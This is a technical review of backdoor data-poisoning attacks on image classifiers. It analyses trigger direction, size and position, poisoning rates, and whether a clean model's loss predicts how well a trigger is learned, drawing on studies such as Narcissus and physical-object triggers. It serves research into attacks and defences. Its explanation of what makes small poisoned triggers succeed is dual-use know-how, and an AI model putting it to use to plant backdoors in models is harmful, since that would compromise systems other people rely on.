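An attacker chooses a trigger's direction as well as its strength. Two triggers can change an image by the same total amount but in different directions, meaning different combinations of pixels. Some combinations, such as overall brightness, vary a lot between clean images. Others hardly vary, so a small shift in one of them is enough to make an image unlike any clean one.

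Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove that the best direction for a trigger of a given length is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. Density here means how likely clean data are to include an image close to a given one. Their upper bound on the backdoored model's error includes the share of clean examples whose distance from their class average, measured along the trigger's direction, is at least a quarter of the trigger's length. The model confuses triggered examples with clean ones less often when that share is smaller.

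For Gaussian data, the density falls fastest in the direction with the smallest variance. For a trigger of length 8, a quarter of the length is 2. If the clean data have a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction, 4.6% of them lie at least 2 from the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only 0.006% do. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, such as a pixel that is black in every training image, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds if there is enough training data.

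Flynn and colleagues arrive at the same direction from their own formula. Under the squared loss, the direction affects the alignment only through a quantity that, for the data's main axes of variation, equals

$$g=\frac{1}{\lambda+\tau s^2}$$

where *s*² is the variance of the clean data along the axis, *λ* is the penalty on large weights and *τ* is a constant that depends on the data. A larger *g* always means a larger alignment. With *λ* = 0.1 and *τ* = 1, it is 0.9 for an axis with a variance of 1 and 9.1 for one with a variance of 0.01. The clean data give the classifier few examples of movement along the second axis, so little stands in the way of a large weight there. Measuring a shift against the spread of the data is also the idea behind the Fisher ratio, a standard measure of how well two groups separate.

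The experimental results are mostly consistent with this explanation. In the ResNet-18 runs, the attack worked best when the trigger followed a low-variance direction of the images. Wang, Kundu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with two-dimensional data, 100 training examples and 20% poisoning. They tried triggers of three lengths at five angles and repeated each run 20 times. The backdoor failed least often when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the two class averages.

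One of the other directions ran straight from the non-target class to the target class. A clean model would change its answer most readily in that direction, so the simulation is some evidence against choosing triggers by a low target-label loss. But the right-angled direction also had the smallest variance, 0.5 compared with 3 along the line between the classes, so the simulation can't separate the two explanations.

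Their evidence from published attacks is weaker. They compared four triggers on CIFAR-10 and found that three of them (a subtle image warp and two triggers designed to be hard to detect) changed the low-variance dimensions relatively more than the BadNets patch did. They take this as confirming the theory, but the attacks differ in many other ways, and the BadNets patch often has a success rate near 100% despite its less favourable direction.

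### When the loss carries no information

These results lead to a case in which a clean model's loss is useless for choosing a trigger. This conclusion follows from the assumptions of Flynn and colleagues, though they don't discuss a clean model's loss on triggered images.

The paper assumes that the trigger's direction is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, and that correlations in the data don't link the two. It justifies this by arguing that nobody designs an ordinary patch to resemble a class, and that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.02.

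Under this assumption, with plenty of training data, a clean classifier has no weight in the trigger's direction. If *w* stands for its weights, its score for a triggered image is

$$w\cdot(x+\alpha v)=w\cdot x+\alpha\,(w\cdot v)=w\cdot x$$

because *w · v* is zero. The score is the same with and without the trigger, so the loss is too, for either label. That holds at every strength and for every direction that meets the assumption. Yet the success of the attack depends on both. In the example above, the alignment at a strength of 0.5 is about twice that at a strength of 2, and it can be far higher in a low-variance direction than in a high-variance one. All these triggers get the same loss from the clean model.

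The simplest example is the pixel that is always black. If black has the value zero, the pixel contributes nothing to any gradient, and the penalty on large weights keeps its weight at zero. Changing the pixel therefore does not change the clean classifier's loss, even though this is the direction where the smallest trigger can succeed.

A real clean model's loss would differ slightly between such triggers, because the model learns from a limited number of images and no trigger is perfectly perpendicular to the class difference. A tester could rank triggers by these differences, but the ranking would mostly reflect chance overlaps with the classes and would be a poor guide to how easily a model learns each trigger.

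Li and Liu's analysis suggests that the problem isn't limited to linear classifiers. They study a two-layer convolutional network on images made of separate patches. One patch holds a feature that identifies the class, and the rest hold noise. The trigger replaces one of the noise patches and is perpendicular to all the class features. They prove that, after training on clean data, the network has high accuracy and the trigger almost never works. After training on poisoned data, the trigger works almost every time.

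The proof also gives the training time the network needs to learn the trigger:

$$T_v\propto\frac{n}{n_p\,\lVert v\rVert^3}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *n*ₚ the number of poisoned ones and ‖*v*‖ the size of the trigger. Doubling the size cuts the time to an eighth, and doubling the poisoning rate halves it. Li and Liu describe training as a race between the trigger and the class features. If there are *K* equally common features, each appears in *n/K* examples, so the trigger does better when there are many features and each is rare.

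So two perpendicular triggers can both have a clean-model success rate close to zero while one takes eight times as long to learn as the other. The theorem covers only the success rate, but the loss should also change little, since nothing in clean training would teach the network to respond to the trigger.

The time formula is only a rough guide to real training. It predicts that raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% would cut the learning time to a fifth, but on 10,000 MNIST images, the time until the success rate stayed above 95% fell only by half. The poisoning rate alone also doesn't account for the effect of training set size. With 200 poisoned images, the success rate was 69% in a set of 2,000 (a 10% poisoning rate) and 99% in a set of 10,000 (a 2% rate).

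The conclusion depends on the assumption that the trigger is perpendicular, which is reasonable for small patches and arbitrary patterns but false for triggers that an attacker computes with a surrogate model to resemble the target class. The loss does vary for those triggers. Deep networks can also react to a pattern in ways a linear classifier can't. For instance, heavy stripes may hide the truck, which raises the true-label loss even if the stripes resemble no class.

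### Low density is different from high loss

*DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) presents the Density-aware Sample-specific Attack, which computes a different faint trigger for each image. The paper derives a formula that treats high loss and the rarity of clean data as separate properties. So even if good triggers move images to places where clean data are rare, a high loss is not necessarily a sign of such a place.

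They assume an ideal victim whose model learns the exact probability of each label in the poisoned data. Consider all the images in that data that look like some image *x*. Some are clean, and the others are poisoned and all carry the target label. Only the clean ones can have another label, and they have one with probability 1 − *p*ₜ(*x*), where *p*ₜ(*x*) is the clean model's probability for the target label. The backdoored model's probability of failure is therefore

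$$1-p_t^{\text{poisoned}}(x)=\big(1-p_t(x)\big)\cdot\frac{(1-\rho)\,q(x)}{(1-\rho)\,q(x)+\rho\,q_T(x)}$$

Here *ρ* is the poisoning rate, *q* the density of clean images and *q*_T the density of triggered ones. The clean model's loss affects only the first factor. The second factor depends on how common such an image is among clean images compared with triggered ones.

The first factor is one minus the target label's probability, which is also the size of the gradient for the target's score. A large value is an advantage in the gradient argument, because the model learns more from each example, but a disadvantage in this formula, because it makes failure more likely. The ideal victim has already learned everything the data contain, so only the head start from existing features matters, not the speed of learning.

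But the head start may matter very little. The table shows the probability of the target label for the texture and the patch from the earlier example, at a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Clean density compared with triggered density | Texture (loss 0.51) | Patch (loss 4.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 2% |
| One thousandth | 96% | 91% |
| One hundred-thousandth | 99.96% | 99.90% |

When such images are as common among clean data as among triggered data, the poisoning has little effect and the clean model's loss determines the outcome. When they are very rare among clean data, both triggers succeed almost every time, and a difference of 4.1 in the loss changes the success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

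A high target-label loss is no evidence of low density, because a classifier estimates how likely each label is for a given image, not how common the image is. For example, an ordinary photograph of a truck has a high loss for the label "bird", but the clean data contains plenty of photographs like it. A trigger that changed nothing would have this high loss and would be useless. Conversely, a clean model may be confident that a patch of coloured noise is a bird, which gives the image a low target-label loss even though nothing like it exists in the clean data.

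The attack reflects this division. Wang, Li and Wong train a separate network to estimate the density ratio and use the estimate to design the triggers. They also add the clean model's target-label loss to the objective, mainly to keep the early stages of the computation stable. The loss has a weight of about 0.01, so the attack favours a low loss only slightly.

They then tested how much the clean model's quality matters, using five networks with 262,000 to 1.2 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was above 99% with all five. The clean model made a large difference only after the victim tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on clean images. The success rate was then 79% with the largest network and 13% with the smallest. The clean model is used in every part of the objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

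The formula's main weakness is that it assumes an ideal victim. Real networks may fail to learn a trigger that an ideal victim would learn from the same data. BppAttack (2022), one of the attacks in the comparison, slightly reduces the number of colour shades in an image. It succeeded on 98% of CIFAR-10 test images at a poisoning rate of 5%, but on only 13% at a rate of 1%. If the clean model gives the real label a probability near 1, an ideal victim assigns a triggered image the target label when the density ratio is below about 0.053 at the higher rate and 0.010 at the lower one. For an ideal victim to produce both results, about 85% of the images would need a ratio between those two values. More likely, the network had too few poisoned examples to learn such a subtle trigger, which neither the density ratio nor the clean model's loss reflects.

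## Do triggers that already push images towards the target label make stronger backdoors?

The designers of several attacks assume that they do. They search for a trigger that lowers the target-label loss of a classifier trained on clean data. They expect such a trigger to exploit features the network already has, and so to need fewer poisoned images than an arbitrary patch and to work on unfamiliar networks. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) gave an early version of this argument, which attributed its trigger's success to information that matched the usual look of the target class.

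Triggers that already push images towards the target label often reach a higher attack success rate. But a trigger with a low enough loss also makes a clean model predict the target label, so some of its success doesn't come from poisoning.

### Narcissus

Narcissus, the 2022 clean-label attack by Zeng and colleagues, uses a trigger that already pushes images towards the target label, and works at very low poisoning rates. The attacker computes one faint pattern that minimises a surrogate model's loss when added to photographs of the target class, and needs no photographs from the victim's other classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet classes that do not occur in CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on photographs of birds, the target class.

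Zeng and colleagues claim that the resulting pattern points into the target class. If the target is "bird", the pattern makes birds more recognisable as birds. It depends mainly on the birds, so it should transfer better to an unfamiliar model than an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which is a small change computed to make a model misclassify an image. Such a perturbation moves a truck across the boundary between "truck" and "bird", and the position of that boundary depends on the model and on the other classes. In nine pairings of surrogate and victim architectures, the attack succeeded on 82% to 100% of test images, and using the same architecture for both did not always give the best result. These results fit the claim, but Zeng and colleagues leave a full explanation of the attack's strength to future theoretical work.

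The table compares the attack with the BadNets patch on equal numbers of poisoned images. PubFig is a collection of celebrity faces.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Patch, dirty-label | Patch, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% | 88.12% | 2.60% |
| PubFig | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% | 0.39% | 0.23% |

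It is unclear how much of this success came from poisoning the training data. The trigger was three times as strong at test time as in training, and a pattern of that strength might fool a clean model too. The paper gives success rates of 0.44%, 0.00% and 0.13% for clean models on the three datasets, but doesn't specify which trigger was used. If it was the Narcissus pattern at full strength, nearly all of the success came from the poisoning. That would be a little surprising, because the much fainter patterns of Huang and colleagues fooled a clean model at least 41% of the time. However, they computed a separate pattern for each image.

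One side experiment suggests that a lower loss does not always make a better trigger. With a surrogate fine-tuned for five passes over the bird photographs, the success rate rose from 77% after 150 updates to the pattern to 97% after 1,000. With a surrogate fine-tuned for fifteen passes, it fell from 91% to 84% over the same range. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the second surrogate had overfitted to the birds, so its loss on them was already tiny and left little room to improve the pattern. A low loss is therefore useful only if the surrogate's loss still responds to features that other networks will learn.

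### Later tests of Narcissus

Other researchers have had mixed results with the attack. In *Silent Killer*, Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) ran their own version without strengthening the trigger at test time. They used 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, 20 times as many as in the original experiment, and the attack succeeded on 59% of images with a ResNet18, 78% with a VGG11 and 85% with a MobileNet-V2.

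Yang, Huang and colleagues (*Checkerboard*, 2026) got much lower figures for Narcissus. They poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images, limited the change to 10 brightness levels per pixel instead of 16, and used the same strength at test time. The attack succeeded on 0.53% of test images, and on 0.97% when they made the trigger one and a half times as strong. In a separate comparison with 500 poisoned images and each attack's published settings, Narcissus succeeded on 50.1%.

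Neither group repeated the 25-image experiment exactly, and Yang and colleagues also used a different target class, airplanes instead of birds. Both groups were presenting their own attacks, so they had less reason to tune a competing one carefully. Still, 50% with 500 images is hard to reconcile with 97% from 25, and the original result probably depends heavily on the stronger test-time trigger, the target class or implementation details. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a paper on detecting and removing backdoors, does report making working Narcissus triggers for two more datasets, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German traffic signs), so the method is usable outside the original experiments.

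The 0.53% result also reveals a gap in the argument for Narcissus. Yang and colleagues gave the surrogate the same architecture as the victim, which should have helped, but the pattern almost never caused a photograph from another class to be classified as the target. Minimising the loss on photographs of the target class evidently doesn't guarantee a low target-label loss on photographs of other classes, at least when the pattern is this faint. In the same test, a plain checkerboard that has little effect on clean models succeeded on 95.72% of images.

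### Positive, neutral and negative triggers

In 2024, Huang and colleagues compared positive triggers, which lower the target-label loss, with neutral triggers and with negative triggers, which raise it. They expected positive triggers to be easier to learn during training and negative ones to work poorly.

The researchers computed positive and negative triggers separately for each image, normally changing each pixel by at most about 13 brightness levels. A trigger that pushes dogs towards "cat" therefore looks different on each dog. They classed the BadNets patch as neutral, along with Marksman, a 2022 attack in which a neural network generates a faint trigger for each image.

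The experiment used CIFAR-10 with "horse" as the target label. Huang and colleagues computed the positive and negative triggers with one clean PreResNet18 and used a second to measure how often each trigger works without poisoning. They then poisoned 1% of the training images with one type of trigger at a time, changed those images' labels to "horse" and trained a new network. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the other two are calculated from those.

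| Trigger | Success on clean model | Success on backdoored model | Points added by poisoning | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 74.82% | 99.91% | 25.09 | 99.6% |
| BadNets patch (neutral) | 0.52% | 99.87% | 99.35 | 99.9% |
| Marksman (neutral) | 0.63% | 32.77% | 32.14 | 32.3% |
| Negative | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.01% |

The positive trigger has the highest final success rate, but it leads the patch by only 0.04 percentage points, or about four of the 9,000 test photographs. Another training run could easily reverse that order. Before any poisoning, the positive trigger already works on three quarters of the images, while the patch works on almost none, so poisoning adds much more to the patch's success rate.

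The two neutral triggers are an equal problem for using the loss as a predictor. Their success rates on the clean model are similar, at 0.52% and 0.63%, but their final rates differ by 67 percentage points. The paper reports success rates and not losses, so the losses might have separated the two triggers even though the clean model's answers do not. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison, so the evidence comes from one dataset, one target label and one architecture.

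### How much of the success comes from poisoning?

Judging the target-label loss by final attack success overstates how well the loss predicts what a model learns from poisoned images. The loss and the clean-model success rate come from the same predictions. A trigger that fools a clean model 75% of the time will tend to have a low loss and a final success rate of at least 75%, even if the victim's model learns nothing from the poisoned images. Low loss could therefore correlate strongly with final success without predicting anything about learning.

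Subtracting the clean model's rate removes that problem but creates another. Poisoning could add at most 25.18 points to the positive trigger, so it never had a chance to match the patch's 99.35. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement is fairer:

$$\text{share of failures removed}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}{1-\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

By this measure the two triggers are practically equal, at 99.6% and 99.9%. Even this comparison isn't quite like for like, because the images on which a positive trigger still fails are presumably the hardest. A better experiment would lower the poisoning rate until neither trigger gets close to 100%, then compare how many poisoned images each needs for the same gain.

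An attacker who only wants triggered images to receive the target label may not care whether the success comes from the trigger's existing push towards that label or from training on poisoned data. But anyone testing whether low loss makes a trigger easier to learn has to separate the two effects.

Huang and colleagues anticipated the objection that their attack might be just an adversarial perturbation. In the test described earlier, they tried triggers from four surrogate networks on a clean PreResNet18. They extended this test to a PreResNet18 backdoored with 1% poisoning. These triggers could change pixel values by at most 8 brightness levels. The last column of the table comes from a separate clean-label experiment with 10% poisoning and the usual, stronger triggers.

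| Network that computed the triggers | Clean model | Backdoored model | Points added | Share of failures removed | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89% | 81.57% | 40.68 | 69% | 60.37% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80% | 84.06% | 40.26 | 72% | 74.86% |
| ResNet18 | 61.36% | 96.82% | 35.46 | 92% | 95.07% |
| PreResNet18 | 75.52% | 96.52% | 21.00 | 86% | 92.22% |

Poisoning adds 34.35 points on average, which is good evidence that the networks learn something from the poisoned images and that the attack isn't purely adversarial. But 55.4 points of the 89.7% average final rate were there without poisoning. The test also includes no neutral trigger, so it can't show that the positive triggers were easier to learn.

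The table offers some support for using the loss to rank triggers. The more often a set of triggers fools the clean model, the better it generally works after poisoning, and the only reversal is between the two ResNets at the top. The differences are much larger in the clean-label experiment, where poisoning is less effective and success rates range from 60% to 95%. Poisoning also removes a larger share of the failures when the triggers fool the clean model more often, apart from the same reversal, so the pattern isn't due only to the triggers' success before poisoning. With just four networks, though, this could be a coincidence. EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNet-V2 differ by only 3 points on the clean model but by more than 14 in the clean-label attack.

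A backdoor's success rate during training doesn't show whether the trigger would also work on a clean model. In Yu and colleagues' clean-label attack, the success rate was fairly high from the beginning of training and then stabilised. The network may have learned the trigger quickly, or the trigger may have worked as soon as the network could recognise the ordinary classes. Training a second network on clean data and testing it with the trigger at the same points would distinguish these explanations.

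The same problem affects attempts to remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues applied two defences to a network on which the trigger succeeded 98.53% of the time. One reduced the success rate to 7.19%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 94% to 39%. The other reduced the success rate to 28.45%, and accuracy fell to 67%. They conclude that the defences don't work against positive triggers. However, a defence that perfectly undid the poisoning would leave a clean model, and similar triggers fool a clean model about three quarters of the time. A defence against backdoors can't be expected to remove this remaining success, because it doesn't come from a backdoor.

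### Where a low loss helps most

In Huang and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker wants to choose any class as the target at test time. The network therefore has to learn a separate link between trigger and label for each class, from only a fraction of the poisoned images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images and 200 classes, a poisoning rate of 1% leaves five poisoned images per class.

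The comparison attack extends BadNets by giving every class its own black-and-white patch in its own position. The table shows the average success over all target classes. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Classes | Patches, dirty-label 1% | Positive, dirty-label 1% | Patches, clean-label 10% | Positive, clean-label 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 99.32% | 93.13% | 46.28% | 86.83% |
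| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.71% | 98.53% | 10.84% | 92.22% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 23.6% | 85.48% | 0.03% | 39.83% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.23% | 22.23% | 0.83% | 24.01% |

Positive triggers have the largest advantage when the network has little opportunity to learn an arbitrary pattern. Patches do well when the poisoned images have wrong labels and there are only ten classes, but they fall far behind on traffic signs, where the network has more links to learn. When the poisoned images have correct labels, patches do badly even on CIFAR-10.

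The exception is SVHN with wrong labels, where patches do 6 points better. The paper doesn't explain why. Digits are simple images, so a fixed patch may be easy to pick out, and ten classes leave enough poisoned examples for each patch. Once patches succeed nearly every time, positive triggers gain no advantage from already pushing images towards the target label, and they still have the disadvantage of varying from image to image.

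More poisoning closes some of the gaps. At a dirty-label rate of 10%, patches reach 94.25% on GTSRB and positive triggers 95.12%, so a difference of 62 points shrinks to less than one. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found a similar pattern with another attack on many classes at once. Its triggers, which encode classes using a network's internal features, did much better than patches at low poisoning rates, but patches reached perfect success at high ones. The network learned the patches only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit. Tying a trigger to existing features therefore seems to reduce the number of poisoned images and the training time an attack needs, more than it raises the success rate the attack can eventually reach.

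On Tiny ImageNet, the gap remains at 10% poisoning, with 63.52% for positive triggers and 5.03% for patches. But patches may be a poor baseline with 200 classes. A third type of trigger in the same test, which slightly warps the image and was not designed to lower the loss, reached 50.40%. Most of the difference between positive triggers and patches on this dataset therefore needs another explanation.

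The clean-label results also look less impressive when compared with a clean model's. On CIFAR-10, positive triggers succeed on 92% of images and patches on 11%, a gap of 81 points. But a clean PreResNet18 already gives the target label to about 75% of images with a weaker version of the positive triggers, so poisoning probably accounts for no more than 17 of their 92 points. For patches, it accounts for roughly 10 of the 11. Poisoning still removed a far larger share of the clean model's failures for positive triggers than for patches, but most of the 81-point gap existed before any training on poisoned data.

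The paper gives no clean-model rate for positive triggers on GTSRB, but raising the clean-label poisoning rate from 10% to 50% increased their success only from 39.83% to 42.89%. Such a small gain would be expected if most of the success came from the adversarial effect, although the learned part may have levelled off early. On Tiny ImageNet, the same increase raised success from 24.01% to 55.57%, so the network must have learned a good deal from the extra poisoned images.

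### Why did the negative trigger fail?

Huang and colleagues take the negative trigger's failure as a sign that such triggers are a bad choice. The trigger may have failed partly because of its high loss. The network would have to learn to treat features that normally count against "horse" as evidence for it, while training on the clean photographs reinforces the opposite.

But the negative trigger also lacks a shared pattern. It can be any change to an image that makes "horse" less likely, which might mean making a truck look more like a truck or a cat more like a cat. The poisoned images would then share a label but no visible feature for the network to connect with it. Positive triggers also differ between images, but each adds something that a network already associates with horses.

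The results for neutral triggers suggest that using the same pattern on every image matters a great deal. The BadNets patch is identical on every image and reached 99.87% attack success, while Marksman's triggers vary and reached 32.77%, although neither affects clean models. In the attack on all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once, with 1% poisoning, patches succeeded on 94.71% of images and warping triggers on only 5.62%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a network memorises a few specific patterns far more easily than it learns to recognise a procedure applied to the image. This could explain why the negative trigger failed without reference to its loss.

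Separating the explanations would require testing a single fixed pattern that raises the target-label loss on every image, like the stripes in the earlier example. If the network learned this pattern as easily as a neutral patch, the high loss would not explain the result. None of the four triggers in the experiment is such a pattern, so the result is weak evidence against high-loss triggers in general.

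### One low-loss pattern for every image

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that pushes many images towards a wrong label. As a trigger, it has a low target-label loss and, like a patch, is the same on every image. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) described such patterns as more effective than a plain three-by-three square in BadNets-type attacks.

In 2023, Lederer and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison between a colourful eight-by-eight-pixel patch and a patch of the same size that they had optimised to make a clean surrogate predict the target label. They used the same surrogate and clean-label poisoning procedure for both patches. The procedure adjusts the poisoned images so that training on them changes the network's weights in the direction the attacker wants. With 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the optimised patch raised the success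 rate from 57% to 96% on ResNet18, from 25% to 97% on VGG11 and from 15% to 42% on MobileNet-V2, an average gain of 45.76 percentage points.

This is better evidence that low loss strengthens a backdoor than the comparison of positive triggers with patches, because both triggers are fixed patterns of equal size. Lederer and colleagues also observed that attacks of this type work best where the optimised pattern is best at fooling the surrogate, and they blame MobileNet-V2's low figure on a pattern that fooled it poorly. But the gains include the optimised patch's success on a clean model, so they again mix the adversarial effect with whatever the network learned. The comparison also covers only attacks that make a model label one chosen class as another.

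A low-loss pattern can fail, too. An earlier attack that used universal perturbations and changed the labels had succeeded on 96% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images. When Lederer and colleagues kept the labels correct and simply added such a pattern to 600 MNIST digits, the success rate averaged 78.72% over all 90 pairs of digits, but was only 24.65% for turning a 3 into a 1 and 26.53% for turning a 0 into a 4. They suspect that some digits are so easy to recognise that the network can learn them without using the trigger, however well it matches the target class. Adjusting the poisoned images as in the CIFAR-10 experiment raised the average to 97.03%. They computed the triggers the same way both times, so a clean model's loss would not have predicted the improvement.

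## Why do triggers that a clean model ignores still work?

In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a clean model ignored both the BadNets patch and Marksman's triggers. After poisoning, the patch succeeded almost every time, while Marksman's triggers succeeded only about a third of the time. The difference comes from how well the network learned each trigger from the poisoned data.

### How poisoned data teach a network the pattern

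In the earlier example, 75 CIFAR-10 photographs carry a patch and the label "bird". No other training image has the patch, so the patch predicts the label perfectly. Real features of birds, such as wings, are less reliable, since airplanes have wings too and some bird photographs don't show them.

The patch predicts the label "bird" perfectly only because it is so rare in clean data. If another 75 ordinary photographs, spread evenly over the ten classes, also contained the patch, only 55% of the images with it would be labeled "bird". With 750 such photographs, the figure would be 18%.

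It also helps that the patch looks the same every time. Each poisoned image's gradient has a part *s* that comes from the patch and a part *rᵢ* that comes from the rest of the picture. Over *N* poisoned images, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i = N s+\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The shared part grows in proportion to *N*. If the other parts are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of *N*. With 75 images, the shared part is 75 times as large as for one image, while the rest is only about 9 times as large. A trigger that looks different on every image loses much of this advantage.

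Wu and colleagues measured how well the gradients agree during training on CIFAR-10. They used the Blended attack, which mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. Their measure, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, compares the average of a weight's gradient *g* over many examples with its variance:

$$\text{GSNR}=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}[g]}$$

The ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, especially early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned images all training the model towards one class, while the clean images train it towards ten. A shared trigger should also make the gradients agree more, but they didn't test mislabelled images without a trigger, so it isn't clear how much more. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, there were too few poisoned images to dominate training,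 even though their gradients agreed.

Since clean training doesn't strengthen a response to the patch, the clean model's loss says little about how quickly a network could learn it.

### Strength as a property of the training data

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, treat a trigger as one more feature of the training data, like a cat's ears or a blue sky. Let *g(k)* be a model's average output for the target label on unseen triggered images when exactly *k* training images carry the trigger. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

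$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

The total effect of *p* poisoned images is the sum of these gains:

$$g(p)-g(0)=\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}s(k)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues use the classification margin as the output, which is roughly the lead of the label's score over the other classes, but they note that cross-entropy would also work. With cross-entropy, *g(0)* is the target-label loss averaged over many clean models. A clean model can therefore be used to measure the starting point but not the gains. They assume that a trigger does poorly at the start, since otherwise the model would already count as compromised.

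To estimate the gains, they put a red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to a single target class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The output for the target label on triggered images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the training data, while the output on clean images stayed the same. However, a random half nearly always contains between 220 and 280 of the 500 poisoned images, so the experiment doesn't show what the first few do.

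The strength of a trigger also depends on how many poisoned images are already in the training set. In one of eight test attacks, with wrong labels and 5% poisoning, the strength was essentially zero when each model trained on half the data. It was much higher when each model trained on 30%, which lowers the typical number of poisoned images from 1,250 to 750. Presumably 1,250 images were enough for the network to learn the trigger fully, so more examples added nothing.

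Some features work as triggers without any poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make an ordinary classifier answer "tennis ball", and a clean model's target-label loss should reveal this. Hats have no obvious connection with cats in the original photographs, but Khaddaj and colleagues turned them into a trigger by pasting computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and leaving the labels correct. After training, adding a hat to other images pushed the model towards "cat". A clean model's loss for "cat" would probably have been a poor predictor of this effect.

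### Size, position, colour and poisoning rate

Experiments by Abad and colleagues show which properties of a plain square patch matter most for learning. They set the patch's width and height to 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's and placed it in one of the four corners or in the middle. They made it black, white or a randomly chosen green, but left out green on MNIST because the digits are greyscale.

Patch size mattered more than the poisoning rate. A higher poisoning rate could raise attack success sharply with a 4% patch, but it often made little difference with an 8% patch. AlexNet, the most resistant of the four networks, gave the target label to about 10% of MNIST digits when a white patch of 4% or 6% was in the bottom-left corner. With an 8% patch, it did so for as many as 80%.

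The comparison between patch size and poisoning rate is reasonably fair because both varied by a factor of four. The poisoning rates ran from 0.5% to 2%, and doubling a patch's width quadruples its area. Li and Liu's formula also predicts that doubling the width shortens learning more than quadrupling the poisoning rate does, although the formula describes a much simpler network. The poisoning rate might matter more below 0.5%, where a network has very few poisoned examples to learn from.

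The MNIST results are further evidence that no position or colour is best everywhere. White patches worked well in the corners, but black ones did not because the corners are already black. On TinyImageNet, corner patches mostly had a success rate of about 0%, though a green 8% patch reached up to 40%. Abad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which should in principle detect a pattern anywhere in the image, sometimes also learn its exact location.

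Wu and colleagues found something similar when they moved the BadNets patch after training. On CIFAR-10, a network that had learned the patch in the top-left corner also responded to it in the top-right corner, but not in either bottom corner. Random left-right flips during training could explain this, but the pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100.

Recent attacks on other kinds of model seem less sensitive to these choices. *BadDet+* (2026) compared a blue square with green, red, yellow and multicoloured ones in attacks on two object detectors, and colour made very little difference to success. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its attack remained effective with four trigger sizes and six placements, one of them random. These attacks may be strong enough to hide the differences, as happened in Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, where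 position stopped mattering once the patch reached 8%.

### Which of these factors would a clean model's loss register?

The loss can't register the poisoning rate at all, because the clean model's training data contain no poisoned images.

A clean model probably responds to trigger size to some extent. *BadBone* (2026), which studies attacks on pretrained image models that users adapt to new tasks, gives a clean-model success rate of 13.46% for a trigger of size 5 and 17.02% for one of size 10. With larger triggers, the success rate on the backdoored model rose to 98%. The success rate therefore rises with trigger size on both models, but the increase on the clean model is small compared with the effect of poisoning.

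A patch's position should affect the true-label loss when the patch covers the object. On MNIST, a patch in the middle hides part of the digit, and small patches there worked badly. A high true-label loss might have been a useful warning in that case. But it wouldn't have helped on TinyImageNet, where the corner patches failed even though they probably hid very little.

A black patch on a black corner leaves the image unchanged, so the loss is the same with and without it. A white patch in the same corner makes a good trigger, but it may also leave the loss almost unchanged, as in the earlier example of a pixel that is always black. The loss would then be similar for a trigger that can't work and one that works very well, whereas comparing the pixels with and without each patch would distinguish them.

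Abad and colleagues also used Grad-CAM heat maps to see which parts of an image influence the networks' answers. They chose a successful attack on CIFAR-10 with a black 8% patch in the top-left corner. For three of the four architectures, adding the patch hardly changed the clean model's map but shifted the backdoored model's map towards the patch.

### Why earrings failed as a trigger

Physical objects give a clearer example of a trigger that is hard to learn. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects. They used these to retrain the last layers of three face-recognition networks. A quarter of the training photographs showed the trigger object and were labeled as the target person, a far higher poisoning rate than in the experiments on CIFAR-10.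 The table gives the average attack success rate over ten target people.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

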